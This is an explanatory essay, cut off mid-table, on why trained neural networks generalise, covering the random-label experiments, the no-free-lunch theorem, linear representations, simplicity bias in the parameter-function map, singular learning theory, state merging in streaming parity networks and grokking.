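# Why learned neural representations capture structure that generalises beyond training

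## What needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. To train it, engineers give it examples with the right answers, measure how wrong its outputs are with a single number (the loss), and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, repeated many thousands of times, is called gradient descent. Each step replaces every weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

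The loss depends only on the training examples, yet trained networks often give correct answers on inputs that differ considerably from them. The patterns of activity inside the networks often keep their organisation on such inputs too. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

Suppose a network is trained to name the shape in small images, each of which contains one red or blue square or circle. Training might produce a network that responds to whatever distinguishes squares from circles, or something like a lookup table that stores every training image with its label. Both have zero training loss, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect the first.

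### The random-label experiment

Large networks can do the second thing, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one, which destroyed any connection between picture and label. They left the networks and training settings unchanged. They then did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below, in per cent, come from runs without regularisers, which are methods that discourage memorising, such as a penalty on large weights.

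| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the results in the last column are at chance level. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks apparently learned the regularity that remained and memorised the rest. Regularisers do not explain the good results on true labels,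 because turning on two of them only raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR10, cropped as in the experiment, that is roughly 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

This was awkward for the textbook account of generalisation, which relied on the capacity of a family of functions, meaning roughly how flexibly the family can fit arbitrary data. If a family is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to real labels is unlikely to be luck, and one can prove that error on new data will be close to error on the training data. There is no such guarantee for a family that can fit anything. Considering only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not restore the guarantee.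 If those functions were a small, inflexible part of the family, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The classical theorems are still correct, but their conditions do not hold for these networks, so the good test results need some other explanation.

A network that memorises random labels may still learn something reusable about what images are like, even though its answers on new images are worthless. In the experiments of *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks were trained on random labels and then trained further on fresh images. The pretraining sometimes helped, but in other conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

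### No free lunch

No learning method can generalise well on every problem, as the toy case shows. Its four objects can be sorted into two labelled groups in 2⁴ = 16 ways. After a learner sees the labels of the red square, the red circle and the blue circle, two of the 16 sortings fit, and they disagree about the blue square. If all sortings are equally likely, any prediction about the blue square is right half the time.

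The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s, extends this to learning in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for problems with two possible labels. Averaged over all such problems, every learner, including a deep network, has 50% accuracy on unseen examples, the same as random guessing.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces the problem to averaging over all labellings as if each were equally likely. Under that assumption, the training labels give no evidence about the remaining labels. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need, and so rejected, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels are random.

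When many functions fit the data equally well, a learner tends to end up with some of them rather than others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. The theorem implies that a learner needs an inductive bias that matches the world to succeed beyond its data. This is close to a truism, and saying that a network has "a good inductive bias" only restates that it generalised. An explanation has to describe the bias, trace its origin, and give a reason why it suits the problems people actually pose. The theorem does not rule out general theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that classical results guarantee, for any sufficiently simple family of functions, that a learner with enough data will come close to the best function in the family. How good that function is depends on the domain.

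### Inside the network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list, called its activations. The representation of an input at a given layer is the activations it produces there. These activations can also be treated as a point in activation space, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as having one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

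A network's representations can change a great deal from layer to layer. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, tracked how a well-known 152-layer image network represents ImageNet photographs. At layer 34 the representations formed a single cloud of points. By layer 97 the cloud had split into animals and objects, and clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140.

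For the toy case, imagine a layer with just two neurons and these activations:

- blue circle (0, 0)
- red circle (2, 0)
- blue square (0, 1)
- red square (2, 1)

Changing a circle into a square adds (0, 1) to the representation, whatever the colour. A concept direction is the direction in which the representation moves when one property of the input changes, so (0, 1) is the concept direction for shape. The concept direction for colour is (2, 0), or any multiple of it.

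A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to read off a property. Here the probe "second number above 0.5" finds all the squares. An intervention is a change to the activations themselves, to test whether the output depends on them. For example, a researcher could add (0, 1) to the activations of a red circle, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output switches from "circle" to "square". If it does not, the later layers were not using the information the probe found. A successful probe is evidence that a representation has formed, but evidence that the network uses it has to come from interventions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates these two claims.

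Probes and concept directions are also easy to confuse, since both are stored as lists of numbers. If the toy layer is changed so that a square adds (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), the blue square sits at (1, 1) and the red square at (3, 1). The concept direction for shape is then (1, 1), but the best probe still uses only the second number. Using the direction as a probe, by adding the two numbers, gives 2 for both the red circle and the blue square, so it fails to separate circles from squares. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the difference formally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a matrix A rewrites the activation space in new coordinates, a direction v becomes Av, whereas a probe w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

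The tilt also affects generalisation. In a cross-condition test, a researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, for example training it to tell shapes apart on red objects and testing it on blue ones. In the untilted layer, the line halfway between the two red points is "second number equals 0.5", and it sorts the blue objects correctly. In the tilted layer, the halfway line is "the two numbers add up to 3", so the blue square, whose numbers add up to 2, falls on the circle side. Shape has a consistent direction in both layers, but that direction is at right angles to colour only in the untilted one.

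### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Whether this holds in real layers, which have thousands of neurons, is an empirical question. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activations h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. The activations for a red square would be the vector for "red" plus the vector for "square".

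The claim that models represent every feature as a single direction is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. The weaker claim that models represent some features this way is well supported, but it is almost impossible to refute because any feature that fails the test can be called an exception. Results also depend on the test set. Adding and subtracting vectors from GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to what?" in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. The survey recommends tying every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs.

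A direction found on one distribution is not guaranteed to hold on another, so the linear representation hypothesis describes a kind of structure without explaining why it would hold on new inputs. The hypothesis also doesn't explain where the structure comes from. Proofs that the usual training objective favours linear structure cover only a network's final layer, but experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues treat this mismatch as an open problem, along with why some features become linear and others do not.

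### Four kinds of generalisation

"Generalises" can mean quite different things. The least demanding sense is success on new samples from the training distribution, such as the 10,000 CIFAR10 photographs held back for testing. Both the classical theory and the random-label experiment concern this case.

Generalising to inputs longer than those in training is harder. Suppose a network learns to tell whether a row of shapes has an even number of squares, using rows of up to ten shapes, and is then given rows of fifty. A method that goes along the row and switches between "even" and "odd" at each square works at any length, but one that relies on patterns typical of short rows may fail on longer ones.

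Networks may also face new combinations of known properties, such as blue squares in the test set when the training set had none. Additive representations would help a great deal here, because three properties with ten values each make a thousand combinations, but thirty vectors are enough to build them all. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if concepts add up in this way, two combinations per concept value can be enough for perfect performance on all the rest. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a partial converse. For classifiers trained by gradient descent with the standard loss, stable success on new combinations requires that concepts add up and that the directions of different concepts be at right angles, which they were not in the tilted layer. This result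 describes models that already succeed, and a network trained from scratch may never do so.

Success on longer inputs or new combinations is called out-of-distribution generalisation, because both come from a different distribution than the training data. A new task instead requires a different kind of output, and a network that does well on new samples can still fail at it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the law that best described them bore no resemblance to Newton's.

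### Three questions that run together

"Why do networks generalise?" bundles up three questions, and an answer to one can easily pass for an answer to all of them.

One question is why a general solution exists, and the answer lies largely in the data. A large network can express both a general rule and a lookup table of the training examples, but it can learn a rule only if the data follow one. With random labels there was no rule, so no training method could have found one.

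Another question is why training finds the general solution when a lookup table would fit the training data just as well. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks trained easily even on random labels, and concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be the cause of generalisation.

The remaining question is why the solution holds on new inputs. If every square in the training set is red and every circle blue, colour predicts the label as well as shape does. A network that responds only to colour will classify new samples from the same distribution perfectly without having memorised anything, but it will misclassify a blue square.

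Researchers explain this generalisation in several ways. One explanation is that networks favour simple functions, and the rules behind real data also tend to be simple. Another is that gradient descent builds general algorithms piece by piece, sometimes long after the network has fitted its training set (a phenomenon known as grokking). A third is that the data and the task largely determine how a network arranges its concepts. Researchers who hold this view test it with an abstraction score, which compares the direction of one concept across two contexts. A bolder claim is that different networks converge on a shared representation of the world because all their data come from the same world. Sceptics reply that networks mostly interpolate between training examples and collect heuristics, rules that work over a limited range, so there is less to explain than it seems. There is a similar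 puzzle about how people reason reliably about subjects their ancestors never encountered.

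## The view that networks favour simple functions

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A learner that followed it would generalise well wherever the true rule is simple. The loss does not reward simplicity, but the physicist Ard Louis and his group at Oxford argue that networks favour simple functions even before they see any data, because of how their weights determine the functions they compute.

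### Drawing weights at random

A network's weights determine the function it computes from inputs to outputs, and the mapping from weights to functions is called the parameter-function map. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this map by drawing weights at random, without training, and counting how often each function appeared.

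The functions had seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a string of 128 outputs, one for each combination, describes a function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and could express almost all of these functions.

Some functions appeared again and again in the ten billion random draws. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the rth most common function having a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function takes about 1.1% of all draws and the tenth most common about 0.11%. The formula has no adjustable constants, and changing the distribution of the weights hardly affected the results. Over all 2¹²⁸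 functions, the probabilities would span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. This figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that every function with a high probability was also simple. They measured this with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the output string from left to right. A function that always outputs 0 gives 128 zeros. One that copies its first input gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, which is hardly more complex, whereas 128 coin flips give a string with high complexity.

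"Always 0" is common because a network computes it whenever the constant added at the last neuron is negative enough to outweigh everything else, and most of the other weights can then take almost any value. A network produces 128 unrelated outputs only if many weights take suitable values at once.

### Why complex functions are rare

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

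P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints f's outputs. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, so researchers use an approximation such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map from weights to functions but not on f. If a = 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about a thousand.

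The bound follows from a coding argument. Suppose Alice wants to describe f to Bob, and both know the network and the distribution of its weights. They can in principle work out the probability of every function and agree on a code that gives likely functions short codewords. The codeword for f then needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Adding a fixed number of bits to describe the network gives a complete description of f, and K(f), the length of the shortest description, cannot be greater than the length of this one. So K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + constant, and rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+constant), which means that a function with high probability always has a short description.

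The bound sets only an upper limit on each function's probability. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would also satisfy it, so evidence that networks favour some functions over others has to come from the sampling, not the bound.

One objection is that K(f) depends on the programming language. A random-looking string is simple in a language that has a one-letter command for it. Switching between two languages changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for strings of 128 bits it can be larger than the differences in K(f) being compared. Defining "simple" as whatever networks often produce would avoid the problem, but would make the claim that networks favour simple functions true by definition.

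Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of functions without reference to the network. They got similar results with several measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, so the finding does not simply follow from how complexity is defined. The measures did not agree perfectly, though, and they did not establish which one best captures the regularities in real data.

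### From random weights to trained networks

Suppose training rules out the functions that do not fit the data and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to P(f). Training will then usually pick a simple function if one fits, even though complex functions that fit are far more numerous. With random labels, no simple function fits, so training picks a complex one. This would explain why the same network can both generalise and memorise.

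It also replaces the textbook guarantee that fails for such flexible networks. Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training examples, and P(U) the probability that random weights produce one of them. If training picks functions as described, the expected error ε on new samples satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The number of weights does not appear in the bound, so even a very large network can have a guarantee if random weights are reasonably likely to fit the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10. They used 10,000 training images from each and merged its ten classes into two, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

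| Data | Convolutional network: error | Convolutional network: bound | Fully connected network: error | Fully connected network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and for CIFAR10 they guarantee almost nothing, but they rank the datasets correctly. The 13.4% bound for MNIST implies a P(U) of roughly e^−1,400, which is far larger than the average over all possible labellings of 10,000 images, 2^−10,000, or about e^−6,900. When Valle Pérez and colleagues corrupted the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the true error.

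The calculation relies on approximations, including formulas for infinitely wide networks. More importantly, it assumes that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Researchers have tested this assumption by sampling networks without gradient descent.

### Weakening the preference

All this evidence is correlational. Networks favour simple functions and they generalise, but some other property might explain why they generalise. One way to test this is to change how strongly networks favour simple functions and measure the effect on generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*.

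Some networks have neurons that apply the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, the preference for simple functions depends on σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial random weights. When σ_w is large, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference weakens.

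Mingard and colleagues returned to the seven-input functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors on those rows, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The researchers repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for target functions of varying complexity.

On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned more complex ones. The difference in error shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target.

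Even the σ_w = 8 network is strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This bias is still too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions, since there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely in total. But if the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^−0.8K, the total for complexity K grows as 2^0.2K, so functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely than functions of complexity 50.

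In a further experiment, Mingard and colleagues set a maximum complexity and discarded every function above it. As they raised the maximum beyond the complexity of the target, the errors of the random-choice learner grew steadily, as the textbook theory of capacity predicts. The errors of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed, because it seldom ended up with the complex functions even when they were available. It therefore didn't need an outside limit on its capacity.

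Changing σ_w also changes other things about a network, such as how easily gradient descent can train it, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the preference for simple functions. But Mingard and colleagues also used the preference to predict the results. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity, measured in networks with random weights, by the chance that functions at that level fit the training data. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%, of fitting 64 training examples. For both values of σ_w, the predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, which would be unlikely if the preference played no role.

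On MNIST and CIFAR10, larger values of σ_w also led to more errors. These networks are too big for the full calculation, so the only evidence is that the pattern looks the same. Mingard (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, offers a proof that a prior following Zipf's law is necessary for efficient learning. Mingard also reports that penalising large weights strengthens the bias towards simple functions in a simplified network.

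Mingard and colleagues claim that a preference for simple functions explains why large networks generalise at all, but they leave open why some generalise better than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that most practical improvements raise accuracy by a few per cent. That seems too low, since on CIFAR10 the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues beat their plain network by 33 percentage points. A preference for simplicity that both networks share might explain why both beat guessing, but it cannot explain that gap.

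A preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. In the Boolean experiments, the test rows came from the same table as the training rows and had the same target function, but in real applications the test data often differ more from the training data. In the toy case where colour predicts the label as well as shape does, colour is probably the simpler rule, so a network that favours simplicity will learn the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is normal for hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision, so a trivial solution probably relies on some superficial feature of the training set, and it can pass a test on held-out data and still fail in use. For such problems, the paper therefore proposes a bias against solutions that a very small network can find. The simplicity view is thus much stronger as an account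 of generalisation to new samples from the training distribution than of out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Simple functions and the programs behind them

P(f) concerns only the mapping from inputs to outputs, and two networks can compute the same function with quite different representations. For example, the same final check finds all the squares in both the tilted and untilted toy layers. A preference for simple functions therefore gives no reason to expect one layer rather than the other.

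Mingard and colleagues find the same preference for simple functions in the limit of infinitely wide networks. The standard form of this limit involves no feature learning. They expect feature learning to matter for the best performance on large datasets, but their account of generalisation does not require it. An explanation of organised representations therefore needs a claim about how the network computes its function.

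Furman (2026) hypothesises in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis, the search for a program that fits the data, and that it favours simple programs. Furman defines a program as a computation built from simple pieces, each of which uses only a few inputs. A lookup table and a method of calculation can produce identical outputs and still be different programs in this sense.

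The model for this idea is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It gives every possible program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, discards the programs that contradict the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data are 0101010101, and that "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits while "print 01 five times, then only zeros" takes 30. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ times the weight, so the method predicts that the alternation will continue.

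On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity. But no computer can run the method, and even approximations take exponential time.

Feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer most often produces functions with short programs. This closely resembles the Boolean experiments, in which random weights most often gave a network a function of low complexity. Asked whether the analogy holds, Furman said there was a good chance that it was "like 80% of the story".

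The direct evidence comes from studies of networks' internal workings. In one image network, Olah and colleagues found that a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and that the network uses the same edge detectors for many objects. In grokking, small networks trained on arithmetic switch from memorising answers to computing them with an algorithm. Furman concedes that such clear results are rare, and that they show only that networks can learn programs, not that they usually do.

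Furman also concedes two theoretical gaps. The first is that programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously. Weights that implement one program can be changed gradually into weights that implement another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Until somebody defines which program a given set of weights implements, the hypothesis is not a precise claim. The second gap is that every known general method of searching for programs takes exponential time, while gradient descent takes small local steps and finishes in a reasonable time. Nobody has explained how gradient descent could find programs this way.

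Gradient descent cannot learn some functions that have short programs. A pseudorandom function, of the kind used in cryptography, has a short program, but no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. If gradient descent could learn such functions in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography that relies on them. Solomonoff induction would find the program after relatively few examples, because it ignores computing time. For networks, "simple" would therefore have to mean something like "simple and reachable in small steps", and there is no theory yet of which functions are reachable.

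### Singular learning theory

Furman hopes to close some of these gaps with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory applies to models in which different weights can produce the same function, and it measures complexity by how much of the weight space a solution occupies.

In a network with only two weights, both between −1 and 1, we can call a setting good if its loss is below 0.0001. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc that covers about 0.008% of the square. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ has no effect, and the good settings form a strip that covers 1%. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. In general, the share of settings that are good shrinks roughly as the threshold raised to a power λ, called the learning coefficient. Here λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. Large networks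 have many weights that have no effect on the loss, such as the outgoing weights of a neuron that never fires.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. The probability that it ends up in a given region depends on the region's free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and log the natural logarithm. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. The first term rewards a good fit. The second reflects the room available, because n examples in effect set a threshold of about 1/n, and the share of weights below it shrinks as n^−λ.

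Suppose there are 10,000 examples and two solutions, a simple one with λ = 10 and a complex one with λ = 50. The complex solution's penalty is larger by (50 − 10) × log 10,000, or about 368 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. Reducing the loss by one nat makes the data e ≈ 2.7 times more probable.) To make up for this, the complex solution has to fit better by about 0.037 nats per example, which would mean raising the typical probability of a correct answer from 80% to about 83%. If both solutions fit perfectly, the simple one is preferred.

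The advantage in fit that a more complex solution needs falls from 1.84 nats per example with 100 examples to about 0.00055 with a million. A learner of this kind should therefore start with rough, simple solutions and accept more complex ones as data accumulate, but only if they fit better.

The formula is derived for Bayesian learners with plenty of data, but gradient descent is not Bayesian and may not explore all the regions. Furman suggests that gradient descent nevertheless favours the same solutions, because the gradient vanishes along directions in which changing the weights has no effect, so training tends to get stuck there. This is plausible, but it is only an argument so far. Furman also accepts that the parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions, and credits singular learning theory with explaining why, but warns that this explanation can easily become a tautology.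 A low λ means that a solution occupies a large volume of parameter space. Calling such solutions "simple" doesn't establish that they have short programs or that they suit real problems.

### Why the world would reward simplicity

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions worth learning are simple, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a purely mathematical reason to expect this. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) looks for a reason in physics.

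There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of 100 black or white pixels, so describing an arbitrary probability distribution over them takes about 10³⁰ numbers. But the basic laws of physics usually involve interactions among only a few quantities at a time. If pixels interact only in pairs, 5,050 numbers are enough, one for each of the 4,950 pairs and one for each pixel. Physical interactions are also mostly local. If the pixels form a ten-by-ten grid and only direct neighbours interact, 180 pairs remain. Finally, the laws are the same everywhere, so all horizontal pairs can share one number, all vertical pairs another, and all single pixels a third, which leaves three numbers to describe the whole distribution.

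Lin and colleagues add that complicated things in nature often form in stages. For example, a few physical constants determine how galaxies form, and the galaxies determine what a telescope records. A deep network can undo such a process one stage at a time, whereas a network with a single hidden layer may need exponentially more neurons to do the same.

This is a good reason to think that small networks can express many useful functions, but it is less clearly a reason to expect the preference that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured. Lin and colleagues count the parameters and neurons that a function requires, while Valle Pérez and colleagues measure how well its outputs compress, and a function can be simple by one standard but not the other. The physical argument also applies better to photographs than to categories that people invented. The laws of physics explain why neighbouring pixels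 tend to have similar colours, but they have little to do with how speakers of a language distinguish a cup from a mug.

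## The view that gradient descent builds general algorithms

Even if networks favour simple functions, that does not explain how gradient descent finds one. Some researchers look for an explanation by studying how networks change during training. In two small systems, they have identified the algorithm the network learns and described how it forms.

### Streaming parity

The streaming parity task is the earlier problem of even and odd numbers of squares, with ones and zeros in place of shapes. The network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It has to output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd.

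*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) describes a recurrent network trained on this task. At every step, a recurrent network uses the same weights to combine the next symbol with its current representation, producing a new representation. Here the representation is the activations of 100 neurons, and a further set of weights turns it into an output. The training set held every sequence up to length 10, about 2,000 in all. The trained network was still correct on sequences of 10,000 symbols, the longest tested. The training loss did not favour this generalisation, because a network that failed from the eleventh symbol onwards would have had the same loss.

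A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It starts in one of them, and each input symbol moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the symbol. Each state has an output. The method of switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1 is a finite automaton with two states.

To see whether their network had become such a machine, van Rossem and Saxe treated each representation as a state and counted nearly identical representations as the same state. This is reasonable because what the network does later depends only on its current representation and the symbols still to come, so if two sequences lead to the same representation, the network will treat them identically from then on.

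The number of states first grew until the automaton was a complete tree, with a separate branch for every training sequence, which is in effect a lookup table. Then, just as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, and the automaton was finite. The error on long sequences fell at that moment, for all lengths at once.

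### Why states merge

Representations in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to land on the same point by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why they merge. For example, the sequences 0111 and 1000 both contain an odd number of ones. Suppose their representations are close together, and the network's answer is right for 0111 but wrong for 1000. A small change in a representation makes only a small change in the output, so moving the representation of 1000 towards that of 0111 also moves its output towards the right answer. Gradient descent makes this move because doing so lowers the loss on short sequences. Every continuation in the training set pushes the same way, since 0111 followed by 01 needs the same answer as 1000 followed by 01.

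They turned this idea into equations for two nearby representations that gradient descent can move freely. If the targets agree on every continuation, the final squared distance between the two is

D = d² − N·r·s

where d is their initial distance and N the number of continuations in the training data. The factor r measures how fast training moves the representations compared with the weights that read them, and s how strongly the outputs initially respond to a change in representation. A squared distance cannot be negative, so when D is below zero the two representations merge.

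Small initial weights make this more likely. Each step of the network then multiplies the distance between two representations by some factor G below 1, so representations start out very close together after a long sequence. Roughly, d² shrinks as G^m, where m is the length of the shorter sequence, and s shrinks as G^n, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. Two representations therefore merge if their targets agree on every continuation and

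C < N·G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Suppose G is 0.1. Two sequences of length 10 have only the empty continuation, so N = 1, n = 0 and the right-hand side is 10¹⁰. Two sequences of length 2 have 511 continuations, but the right-hand side is only 511 × 100 = 51,100. Longer sequences should therefore merge more readily, and in the experiment mergers did occur only above a certain length. The trained network consequently kept many duplicate states for short sequences. When van Rossem and Saxe applied a standard procedure that removes duplicates, exactly the two-state machine remained.

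The condition also implies that sequences with different futures should never merge. All 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on every possible future output, whereas about half of all pairs would agree by chance.

Since C is unknown, the theory cannot predict how much data a network needs, but it predicts that mergers require enough data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary between networks with chance accuracy on sequences of length 100 and networks with perfect accuracy, although all of them had fitted the training set. The boundary alone does not favour either view, because Mingard and colleagues also found that larger initial weights weakened the preference for simple functions. The merger theory adds a step-by-step account of how the simple solution arises, and it describes the representations themselves, which the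 simplicity view does not specify.

The theory may also explain the tree. A long sequence passes through the recurrent weights more times than a short one, so each update moves its representation further. Representations that move at different speeds can separate before they merge. In the experiment, this happened more often when the two sequences differed more in length.

The same pattern appeared with a different type of neuron and on tasks defined by randomly generated automata with up to seven states. It appeared only partly in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, which have no recurrent step that could return the network to an earlier state. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden representations did not. Attention patterns determine how much each position draws on the others. Van Rossem and Saxe do not settle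 how merging them could produce an algorithm.

### Grokking

The parity network generalised as soon as it had fitted its training data, but in grokking, generalisation comes long after. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small transformers trained to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate its size or order. With half the table as training data, training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team found the effect after someone went on holiday and forgot to stop a run.

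In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly and generalised to the remaining pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then it was representing numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles.

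Addition modulo 5 illustrates the method. The numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Adding these angles gives 504°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In the example this gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, which is the cosine of 144°. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score made up of terms of the form

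cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

where P is the modulus and k, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle. The term equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
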